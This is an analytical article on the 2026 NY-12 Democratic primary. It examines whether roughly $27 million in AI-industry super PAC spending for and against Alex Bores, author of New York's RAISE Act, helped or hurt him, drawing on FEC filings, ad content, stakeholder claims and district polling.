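# Did AI super PAC money help or hurt Alex Bores in New York's 12th district?

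## The race and the outside money

New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has the highest income per head in the country, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), and Democrats win it so easily that their primary in effect decides who goes to Congress. Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since the early 1990s, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. On 23 June 2026, the district's Democrats nominated Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman, to replace him. Alex Bores, another assemblyman, finished second, 4,303 votes behind.

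The race drew national attention because of Bores. He had sponsored a state law on AI safety, and a political network with money from AI investors and executives set out to beat him. Other groups, some with money from the AI company Anthropic, supported him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the spending at $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him. The combined $27 million was more than half of what AI-related groups had spent on the 2026 elections up to that point. Bores lost, but the result alone doesn't show whether the money helped or hurt him, because without it he might have won, lost by more, or never been in contention.

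### Four candidates for one safe seat

House seats in Manhattan rarely come open, and whoever wins one can expect to keep it for a long time. Many Democrats entered the race, and by spring four of them were leading.

Bores, who was 35, had represented the Upper East Side in the Assembly since 2023. Before politics he was a data scientist at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to government agencies, including immigration enforcement. He left in 2019 and says the immigration work was the reason. Lasher was in his first term representing the Upper West Side, but he had worked in New York government for years, including on Nadler's staff, and Nadler endorsed him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had a large following on social media and had never held office. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who was once married to Donald Trump's adviser Kellyanne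 Conway, ran on a promise to remove Trump from the presidency.

Bores and Lasher differed very little on policy. When an interviewer asked, Bores could not name an issue on which they disagreed. Voters had neither a party label nor an ideological gap to go by, so reputation, neighborhood, endorsements and advertising could matter more than usual.

New York also closes its primaries, so only voters already registered as Democrats could take part. The ads therefore had to persuade committed Democrats in one of the most liberal districts in the country. The researcher Morten Bay pointed out to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, that this made the district an awkward place for a super PAC whose donors included Trump supporters.

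### The law behind the quarrel

Bores's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), applies only to the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* describes its main requirements. Each company must publish a framework every year that explains how it assesses and reduces risks, and must disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to file or makes false statements. The risks are "catastrophic" ones, which Brown and colleagues describe as events that could injure more than 50 people, such as the release of an engineered virus.

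The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 is milder than the one Bores wanted. He and Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the State Senate, had proposed a fine of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The final figures are $1 million and $3 million, which brings New York closer to a similar law in California. The industry network that opposed Bores had fought the original proposal and then accepted the softened one, but it still held the bill against him.

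Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted the day after the vote. This makes it harder to read the result as a verdict on AI regulation, because a Democrat who wanted such laws could vote for either of the two leading candidates.

### What a super PAC can do, and what its filings show

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to New Jersey Globe, it must eventually disclose its donors and must not coordinate with campaigns. It also may not give money to candidates. Money it spends on its own to help or harm a candidate is called an independent expenditure. Direct donations to a campaign, known as hard money, are legally capped. In 2026 an individual could give a House candidate up to $3,500 for the primary.

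Committees report these expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 48 hours for larger sums and within 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. On the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, the treasurer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that no candidate was involved in the spending. Bores could not legally direct the ads that praised him or the ads that attacked him, and he could not stop them either.

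The filings are good evidence of how much a group spent and roughly when, but not of what voters saw. An FEC filing of 14 February 2026 from Think Big, the committee behind the attacks, lists payments for digital advertising to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, at an address in Sparks, Nevada, but doesn't show which platforms finally got the money. In May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and a sister committee were unlawfully hiding the real recipients of their payments. Whether or not the reporting was lawful, people outside the committees can't match the spending to particular ads or particular blocks of Manhattan.

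A dollar buys a super PAC less television advertising than it buys a candidate, because in the 45 days before a primary broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates but can charge outside groups market rates. Even so, the outside money was much larger than what the campaigns had. By 3 June, Bores's own campaign had spent about $1.9 million and Lasher's about $1.6 million.

### Who paid, and when

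Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It argues for a single national framework on AI instead of separate state laws. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, its founders modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat a senator in 2024.

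The network works in Democratic primaries through Think Big, which got nearly all its money from its parent. Think Big spent $8.16 million of its $18.79 million total against Bores, according to *Think Big* (2026), a page that the AI politics publication Transformer compiles from FEC records. The next-largest item is $1.43 million in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois.

Bores entered the race in October 2025. In November Leading the Future announced that it would oppose him, and Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* called him the group's first target. Accounts of the campaign repeatedly say the group wanted to make an example of him. The sums were small at first. LittleSis, a database on the connections of powerful people, counted $118,000 in 2025.

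Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First, the main network on Bores's side, to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit parent $20 million in February 2026. The gift made "Anthropic's super PAC" a convenient label for Bores's opponents to use, but the label is imprecise. Carson told Brown and colleagues that he had first raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations, and Anthropic has said that its gift could not pay for election ads. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, opened with $450,000 for Bores on 19 February.

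Several smaller groups joined it. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also invests in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million and worked through a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Dream NYC, whose only known donor for some time was an Anthropic employee, had spent $581,549 by early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

Guardrails Alliance entered the race last, with a different kind of funding. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, lists its funders as two unions of teachers and professors, the Working Families Party, two progressive groups and individual donors, some of them tech workers. It is hard to call that AI industry money, but the group was set up to counter such money. Its spending therefore belongs to the counter-spending, meaning what outside groups spent for Bores at least partly in response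 to the attacks.

Lasher also had a major backer, former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who came from outside the AI fight. A super PAC funded by Bloomberg had spent about $4.3 million for Lasher by late spring, according to AI Directory. Rogelberg puts Bloomberg's final contribution at $10 million.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores, or for Lasher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches with over $100 million | | Rogelberg |
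| October 2025 | | Bores enters the race | |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future announces its campaign against him | | The New Republic |
| December 2025 | Think Big's first attack ads; total about $118,000 by the end of the year | | NOTUS; LittleSis |
| 14 February 2026 | $1.22 million | | FEC |
| 19 February | | Jobs and Democracy PAC starts with $450,000 | Bloomberg Government |
| May | Over $2.4 million | Guardrails Alliance registers | Campaign Legal Center; Wimbish |
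| Early June | $4.17 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC $3.01 million; You Can Push Back $1.90 million; Dream NYC $0.58 million | Transformer |
| Late spring | | For Lasher: Bloomberg's super PAC, about $4.3 million | AI Directory |
| 10 June | $6.47 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC $3.90 million | FEC; FEC |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Public First's subsidiary, over $6 million; Larsen's pledge, $3.5 million | Brown and colleagues |
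| 18 June | | Guardrails Alliance's first ads, $250,000 | Wimbish |
| Eve of the vote | About $8 million | Public First, about $12 million | NOTUS |
| Final | $8.16 million | All pro-safety groups, about $19 million. For Lasher: Bloomberg, about $10 million | Transformer; Rogelberg |

Think Big was spending in the race from December, and Public First did not join it until 19 February. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but in this race, at least, Think Big spent first.

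The two sides also spent their money at different times. Think Big had spent nearly four fifths of its eventual total by 10 June. On the Public First side, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million by that date and the network finished at about $13.2 million, so roughly 70 percent of its spending came in the last two weeks. Voters saw mostly attacks on Bores in the winter, and for much of the campaign the two sides were much closer to even than in the final totals, which show more than two dollars spent for him for every dollar spent against him.

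### Why the published totals differ

Accounts of the race give at least three totals for the pro-Bores side, and the differences come mostly from which groups each one counts.

The lowest figure, about $13.1 million, covers only Public First's spending and leaves out Larsen, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. The middle figure, $19.26 million, covers all the super PACs that favored AI safety rules and supported Bores. Rogelberg's article rounds it to $19 million. The highest, $21 million, comes from a spokesperson for Leading the Future, who attributed it to "5 dark-money super PACs" without listing them. The spokesperson gave that figure before the vote, when NOTUS put Public First's spending at only about $12 million, yet it exceeds the final count. It may have included ads that the groups had booked but not yet run, or spending against Bores's rivals, which a tally of money "for Bores"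 would miss. Some of the groups supporting him did attack other candidates. Whatever the reason for the gap, the $21 million figure comes from an opponent, so $19.26 million is the better one to use.

The $27.41 million total for the race consists of $19.26 million spent for Bores and $8.15 million spent against him. (Transformer's figure of $8.16 million differs only because of a late correction or rounding.) Some accounts put the total at $26 million, which is close to the sum of the known parts. Think Big's $8.16 million, Public First's $13.16 million, Larsen's $3.5 million, and the amounts last reported for Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance add up to about $25.7 million. Late spending by the smaller groups is the most likely explanation for the gap between $26 million and $27.41 million, though I would not put much weight on a difference of 5 percent.

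Both totals leave out Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher because it had nothing to do with AI. Including it brings the outside money to more than $37 million, of which about $19 million supported Bores and $18 million supported Lasher or opposed Bores. Bores lost with $19 million behind him, but the two leading candidates were close to level in outside money.

### What the ads said

Think Big first attacked Bores over AI regulation, the issue that had brought it into the race. In an early ad, which Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes, it warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." That argument did not set the tone of its campaign. In a June 2025 poll that The New Republic cites, 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act, so accusing Bores of being too hard on AI companies was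 unlikely to turn Manhattan Democrats against him.

In January Think Big began attacking Bores over his work at Palantir. City & State (2026) reported that the committee spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about it, nearly three times what it had spent on its first ad. Palantir's contracts with immigration enforcement are unpopular with NY-12 voters, and Bores himself had been protesting against that enforcement in the street. He sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing the group of false statements, but Think Big continued the attack. Bores's side used an obvious weakness in it, which was that Palantir co-founder Lonsdale was one of the people paying for it.

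By June, attack ads focused on Bores's own backers. During the 4 June debate, the broadcast cut to commercials just as he was about to answer an attack, and three of the five were about him. Izaguirre (2026) described all three in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*. Think Big's ad called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In the next, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had built to destroy Alex Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

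Apart from that early ad, Think Big's attacks hardly mentioned AI regulation, so they are little evidence of whether Democrats will punish a politician for regulating AI. They are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a well-funded group can damage a candidate over his old employer and his donors while its own identity is in the news.

Bores's supporters talked about the attacker at every opportunity. Guardrails Alliance bought its first ads five days before the vote, and one of them said that "AI oligarchs" and a big Trump donor were trying to buy the seat. Besides praising Bores, these ads told voters who was paying for the attacks, and a backlash depends on voters knowing that. (A backlash here means a gain in support for Bores that came from the attacks themselves, or from knowing who funded them.) A voter who saw only the Palantir ad might never have connected it with AI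 companies, but the connection would have been hard to miss for a voter who also saw the robot ad.

The outside support also hurt Bores. Once Public First and Larsen had put millions into the race, Think Big could cite that money as evidence for its "bought and sold" charge, and Bores's rivals repeated the charge for free. At the June debate, Lasher said Bores was telling only half the story by talking about the AI company that opposed him and not the one that supported him. Schlossberg told voters that Bores was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the counter-spending, that argument would have been much weaker, and Think Big would have needed another theme for June.

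### What "helped or hurt" can mean

Whether AI money helped or hurt Bores depends on which money one imagines removing. Any answer compares the real election with a counterfactual, an election in which some of the money was never spent, and people often use different counterfactuals without noticing.

The effect of the attacks alone, *A*, is the difference in Bores's vote between a race with Think Big's ads but no organized reply and a race without the ads. It can be negative if the Palantir and "bought and sold" ads put people off Bores, or positive if enough voters recoiled from the attacker.

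One can instead ask how the attacks and the response they drew affected Bores together. If Leading the Future had ignored him, he would have avoided the attack ads but also missed much of the counter-spending, donations, endorsements and press coverage they brought him. If *R* is the effect of that response, including the damage from the charge that Anthropic owned him, the answer is *A* + *R*. This version of the question matters most to a super PAC deciding whether to attack someone like Bores again, since it cannot separate the attack from the response.

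Or one can ask about all AI money, on both sides. That adds a further piece, *S*, for support that AI-linked donors would have given Bores even if nobody had attacked him:

all AI money = *A* + *R* + *S*

How far this differs from *A* + *R* depends on how much of the support was a response. Larsen said that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who favor regulation, and Guardrails Alliance would have had little reason to exist without an opponent. Public First's case is less clear, because it was founded to oppose Leading the Future but also backs candidates who favor AI rules in general, and the sponsor of the RAISE Act would have been an obvious choice. I think most of the $19 million was a response and *S* is fairly small, but that is a guess about what donors would have done otherwise.

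Adding the effects together is also a simplification, because they changed one another's size. The robot ad would have had no subject without the attacks, and the June attacks relied on the counter-spending. Still, separating the effects prevents a common confusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacks lost Bores 3,000 votes and the response won him 5,000. Then "the ads hurt him" and "the attack backfired" are both true, and two people could argue over which is right while agreeing on every fact.

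All three comparisons hold Bloomberg's $10 million constant. This simplifies the comparisons but may be wrong, because if the attacks made Bores a stronger rival, they may also have given Bloomberg, Lasher's richest supporter, a reason to spend more.

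## What campaigns, funders and reporters concluded

Within a day of the vote, people on both sides of the AI fight were explaining the result, and most had a reason to prefer their own explanation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, argued on social media that it is hard to tell what caused an election result, so super PACs end up measuring themselves by what they spend, and either side can tell its donors that it won. He predicted that the safety groups would point to how close Bores came and that Leading the Future would point to the final result. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the posts on his blog, thezvi, in *AI #174*. The safety groups did talk about how close it was, but Leading the Future hardly talked about the result at all.

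### Claims that the attacks backfired

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, made the boldest claim. He told Axios that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and he credited "the backlash from their push" with bringing Bores so close to winning. Encode AI campaigns for AI regulation and has scrutinized OpenAI's corporate restructuring, so Calvin had good reason to want Bores's attackers to look foolish.

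Calvin's claim rests on a before-and-after comparison with a favorable starting point. Leading the Future announced its opposition about a month after Bores entered the race, when a little-known assemblyman could expect to be in single digits anyway. Between then and June, Bores faced the attacks but also had $19 million in support, endorsements, press coverage and seven months of ordinary campaigning. At best, the claim is about the attacks together with the response they drew, and it doesn't show that the ads themselves won Bores any votes.

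Other supporters of regulation argued that the industry's ad campaign against Bores may have caused a backlash, making voters who knew about it more likely to back him, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Mowshowitz, who wanted Bores to win, distinguished Leading the Future's spending from its decision to announce its target in advance, while Calvin treated them as one. He agreed with Ball that nobody should conclude that the network's money is counterproductive in general. He thought the announcement was what helped Bores, and he says Lasher agrees but doesn't quote him. If Mowshowitz is right, the ads could have hurt Bores as intended while the publicity around them helped him, and the network might have damaged him by spending the same $8 million without the announcement.

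Mowshowitz was also wary of his own side's favorite argument, that a narrow loss is really a win. He still called the result a "Minor Victory" for Bores's backers, but that judgment depended on Lasher's views on AI and on how Mowshowitz expected others to interpret the race, neither of which shows how many votes the money moved.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before the vote, that the cryptocurrency industry's methods do not work for AI. Because she wrote before the result was known, Lasher's victory does not refute her. The close finish does not confirm her explanation of why Bores had risen, either.

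In a statement quoted in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, an NPR report (Moore, 2026), Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" for deciding to make an example of the race and said they had spent more than $10 million on it. He said Leading the Future had threatened to spend $10 million, but federal filings show about $8 million in spending.

His complaint is hard to reconcile with Calvin's claim that the same people nearly put him in Congress. Both could be right if the ads lost Bores votes and the response to them won him more. But a candidate who has just lost has little reason to credit his opponents for how well he did, and his allies have little reason to tell donors that $8 million in attacks worked.

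### Claims that the attackers won

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and called it a disappointment for Public First. The network had by then spent about $24 million in the election cycle, about a third of it on this primary. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* opened by listing the West Side, Bloomberg, OpenAI and Lasher as the night's winners.

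Neither outlet has an obvious stake in the AI fight, so both are more credible than Calvin. But they were judging who won and lost, which doesn't show whether the ads worked. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose and he did, so this would have counted as a win even if the ads had done nothing or had helped him a little. The City & State list also uses "OpenAI" as loosely as Bores's opponents used "Anthropic's super PAC", since the money came from OpenAI's president and other investors.

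Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's loss when Axios asked about it. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's founders, said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national AI framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Politico reported that the network's election-night statement did not mention Bores by name. The network also would not comment on whether the result reflected public opinion about AI.

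Calvin told Axios that Leading the Future had said nothing to celebrate the result, which he took as an admission: "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, saw spin, rather than silence, as the sign of failure. He told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," and accused Carson and other advocates of regulation of trying to spin an embarrassing loss.

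Vlasto's statement is weak evidence for either reading. Leading the Future had nothing to gain by reminding Democrats that money from Trump donors had just helped to beat one of their candidates, so it would have had reason to keep quiet even if its own data showed that the ads had worked.

The views of the winner, Lasher, gave the network another reason not to celebrate. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg reported that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He goes further than Bores on one issue, supporting a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores does not. That position is not unusual among New York Democrats. In July, Governor Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centers in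 the state, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

Ball thought it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, whom he considered the centrist on AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI largely agreed. Their opinions carry some weight because they were criticizing a network that OpenAI's president helps to fund. But Ball had a small personal stake, since he admitted he was saying "I told you so" to people he had argued with in private chats. Overall, he considered the result a wash, or at best a modest win for Leading the Future, and he attributed even a modest win to how much AI safety advocates had talked up the race.

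Leo Schwartz of The Information called the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for Leading the Future. He wrote that the group got the outcome it wanted but turned "what should've been a sleepy race" into national news and probably made voters more likely to think about AI in November. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist who works with two California congressmen, told Schwartz that AI was now a litmus test for candidates everywhere.

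This overstates how quiet the race would have been, since an open Manhattan seat with a Kennedy and George Conway in the field was going to attract reporters. Kovacevich also doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Whichever of them is right about November, the argument that the victory was Pyrrhic is about how the attacks hurt the industry elsewhere, so Schwartz could be entirely right even if the ads had taken thousands of votes from Bores.

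### Verdicts without a winner

The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the fight between Anthropic and OpenAI a draw and said that Bores's popularity had surged after the super PAC targeted him. According to a summary of the article by the news aggregator AInauten News, Bores lost the seat, but the attacks made him a national figure on AI regulation, and he easily beat better-known candidates such as Schlossberg and Conway. The summary also says that Lasher had the advantage in local politics because he was Nadler's protégé and had the party establishment behind him.

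Calling the race a draw treats it as a match between two companies. The race would fit that description if the two sides' spending had large but opposite effects on Bores's vote, or if the $27 million changed nothing. Determining whether the spending did cancel out requires other evidence.

Kovacevich reached a similar conclusion in Rogelberg's article by comparing the result with each side's goals. Leading the Future failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First missed its chance to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion." He also said it was too early to call either strategy a complete success or failure, which is milder than what he told Politico about Carson's side. His organization represents technology companies, but this assessment doesn't obviously favor any of them.

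NPR's reporters were the most careful about causes. Moore wrote that it was unclear whether all the attention had brought Bores closer to victory or further from it. Another NPR report, carried by WYSU and updated after the vote, said the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Both reports were describing the effect of all the AI money, for and against him. A higher profile does not necessarily mean more votes, since some of those ads described him as a former Palantir employee whom corporate interests had bought.

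In March, when the super PACs had spent only $2.55 million, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* found it "very unclear" whether they were having any effect. NPR was hardly more certain after spending had grown more than tenfold. Before the vote, Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told Michigan Public that the AI groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway elections. More spending could not make up for the experiment's lack of a control group.

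Much of the disagreement is about how Bores would have done without the AI money. Mowshowitz thought Lasher would have won easily. Ball called a Lasher win the most likely outcome from the start, and Rogelberg wrote that people expected it. On that assumption, a four-point loss suggests that something helped Bores a great deal. But Bores was also a sitting assemblyman from the East Side of the district who had gotten a law passed and could raise money. If he would have become a serious contender anyway, a four-point loss is quite consistent with $8 million in attacks having hurt him. None of those who gave verdicts based an estimate of his unaided vote on anything more than early polls and general impressions.

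### The message to other politicians

Several of the same people argued that the money was never mainly about NY-12. When Leading the Future targeted Bores in November, it also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" whose approach to AI it disliked. One Michigan Public interviewee said a single junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law in the next couple of years, and thought a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), an essay published during the campaign, Bores likewise presented his race as a test that every other politician would be watching.

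Kovacevich said Leading the Future was telling politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to help anyone who led such a push. Whether either message worked depends on what other legislators now expect to happen to them. That is a separate question from whether the attacks helped or hurt Bores, since other legislators could fear similar attacks even if he benefited from them.

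Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory." He told Politico that the race had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise, and that he would welcome another fight like it. He had just spent about $13 million on a losing candidate and would soon be asking donors for more, so he had a strong incentive to describe the loss favorably. His claim about fundraising can at least be checked. A week after the primary, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the organizers attributed the fundraising to a growing reaction against the industry's attacks on candidates. That explanation concerns donors and is not evidence of how voters in Manhattan reacted.

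Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and had left it as one that politicians didn't seem particularly afraid of. In a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, Peter Wildeford, who also writes about AI policy, argued that candidates used to avoid AI transparency bills because they expected Leading the Future to spend $10 million to destroy them. Now, he argued, they would expect someone to spend $10 million on their side too, and they would become famous in the process. Pat Ryan, a Hudson Valley congressman who had backed Bores, similarly told the New York Times that taking a principled position "comes with backup."

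Leading the Future's plans offer some support for this view. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to run that kind of negative campaign against another candidate. The same week, it announced $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a Republican in an Arizona primary. This evidence is limited to one anonymous source and one purchase, but a group that thought the attacks on Bores had worked well would presumably want to repeat them.

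However, politicians may well have been less afraid of the AI industry by June for reasons that had little to do with Bores. Since November, the White House had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI had begun to support stronger state safety rules and mandatory federal reviews. Carson claimed that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the network.

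Some observers drew the opposite lesson and feared that politicians would become even more reluctant to regulate AI, The New Republic reported after the primary. The treatment of the two leading candidates gives that fear some basis. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, faced $8 million in attacks, while Leading the Future left Lasher, a co-sponsor, alone. A cautious legislator could conclude that it is safe to support an AI law but dangerous to lead the effort to pass one, and few strong bills pass without somebody willing to lead.

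It is also unclear whether the backup Ryan described would come again. In the days after the primary, Kovacevich saw no similar battle coming, and Schwartz found no other race in which the two networks were opposing each other. Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill, had about $1 million in AI super PAC support for his congressional primary. By the end of June, Anthropic had given Public First nothing beyond its original $20 million, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had donated $1 million by mid-July.

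## What the polls show

Claims that the attacks backfired usually rest on the idea that Bores rose in the polls after they began. Pollsters published ten surveys of likely Democratic primary voters in the district between early February and mid-May 2026. Bores averaged about 13 percent in the four February polls and about 22 percent in the four from May. Mostly different firms polled in the two months, so some of the increase may reflect differences between firms rather than a change in support. In late February, two firms interviewing on the same days got results for Bores that were nine points apart.

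### Who paid for the polls

Groups with a stake in the race paid for seven of the ten polls. Clients usually decide whether to release the polls they commission, so a campaign can keep a bad result private.

Leading the Future hired Schoen Cooperman Research for two polls in February. West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) reported that the later one still listed several candidates who had dropped out. Conway's campaign paid for two more polls, and City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) reported the first. The pollster's memo on that poll, GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), describes Conway as competitive, which is why the campaign wanted it published. Bores's campaign also paid for two polls, and Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) gives the results of the March one.

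It is less clear who commissioned the remaining poll from late February, Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026). Transformer got it from Public First, but Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, which summarizes a local news story, calls it a Dream NYC poll. Both groups were trying to elect Bores, so the poll came from his side either way.

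The other three polls have no obvious connection to the AI fight. Honan (*Polling Results*, 2026) surveyed the district in April for the Grand Penn Community Alliance, asking mostly about rebuilding Penn Station. Emerson College Polling conducted its poll for the television station PIX11. Tavern Research, a Democratic firm, has no listed client for its May poll.

An eleventh poll covered only Democrats aged 50 and over. AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, commissioned it. Siena Research Institute's *Special AARP New York/Siena NY-12 Poll* (2026) reported the results on 11 June.

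| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Paid for by | Sample | Margin of error | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 Feb | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | ±5.7 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| 22–25 Feb | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | ±5.7 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| 26–27 Feb | Public Policy Polling | Public First or Dream NYC | 608 | not given | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
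| 25 Feb–2 Mar | GQR | Conway campaign | 500 | ±4.4 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| 9–13 Mar | Hart Research Associates | Bores campaign | 404 | ±5.0 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| 16–22 Apr | Honan | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | ±5.6 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research Associates | Bores campaign | 400 | ±5.0 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | Conway campaign | 500 | ±4.4 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | no separate figure |
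| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | none listed | 910 | ±4.1 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | PIX11 | 425 | ±4.8 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| 27 May–1 June (aged 50+) | AARP | AARP | 416 | ±5.0 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |

A poll's figure should fall within the margin of error of the true figure 95 times out of 100, if the only source of error is chance in who was picked. The margin doesn't cover mistakes about who will vote, or people who never answer pollsters. Public Policy Polling gave no margin, but the standard formula gives about ±4 percentage points for a sample of 608.

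There seem to be no published polls of the race from 2025, and the only one that ran into June surveyed only people 50 and older. *George Conway*, a candidate profile on Prediction Edge, takes its polls from the aggregator FiftyPlusOne and lists the same ten surveys of the wider electorate, with nothing earlier or later. The site's polling average had Schlossberg first with 19 percent, Bores second with 17.6 and Lasher third with 16.7. Those figures match an unweighted average of all ten polls, in which February polls count as much as May polls. Schlossberg hadn't led a poll since March, and he finished with 11 percent.

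### Nine points apart on the same days

Public Policy Polling interviewed voters on 26 and 27 February and found Bores in first place with 20 percent. GQR interviewed voters from 25 February to 2 March and found him at 11 percent, tied with Lasher behind Schlossberg and Conway. Schoen Cooperman, which had just finished a poll, also found him at 11 percent.

With samples of 608 and 500, two polls would rarely differ by more than about four points by chance on a candidate with this level of support. Most of a nine-point gap therefore has to come from how the firms conducted their polls. Pollsters call a lasting difference like this a house effect.

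The list of names could account for some of the difference. Public Policy Polling offered four candidates, with Bores first, after asking voters what they thought of each. Schoen Cooperman offered a longer list, and 11 percent of its respondents picked someone outside the leading four. A longer list doesn't explain GQR's result, though, because GQR named the same four candidates as Public Policy Polling and only 3 percent of its respondents chose anyone else.

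The firms also contacted voters differently. GQR called cell phones and landlines, while Public Policy Polling got two thirds of its answers by text message and the rest by landline. Text surveys may reach more younger voters, who were more likely to support Bores. In Public Policy Polling's sample, he had 31 percent among voters aged 18 to 45 and 10 percent among those over 65.

But age can't fully explain the difference. Bores had 10 percent among people over 65, who already made up 40 percent of that sample, so nearly everyone in it would have to be that old to bring him down to GQR's 11. The people who answered must have differed in other ways too, or the questions affected their answers differently.

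Whether Bores rose depends on how much support he had in late February. Tavern Research and Emerson both had him at 20 percent in the middle of May, which would be a gain of about nine points if he had 11 percent in February and no gain if he already had 20. The later polls from firms without a client in the race are closer to Public Policy Polling's February number than to GQR's, but that would also be true if GQR had been right and Bores then gained support.

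In March, the two AI super PAC networks each gave Transformer a poll that suited their side. Public First's showed Bores narrowly ahead, and Leading the Future's showed him at 11 percent. By then, groups attacking Bores had spent $1.95 million and groups supporting him had spent $602,208. Carson, Public First's co-founder, said of the nearly $2 million in attacks that "the result is that he's leading the primary."

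A single poll can't support that. It measured Bores's standing on two days in February, and Public First had no earlier result to compare it with. His one-point lead over Lasher was well within the margin of error. Lasher was far ahead in the prediction markets that Transformer checked, but not in any of the three polls it discussed.

Earlier polls by Schoen Cooperman for Leading the Future had Bores at 9 percent in early February and 11 percent about two weeks later, after Think Big, part of the same network, had put more money into attacking him. Each poll surveyed only 300 people, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. Still, the network's published polling shows no sign that the ads were reducing his support.

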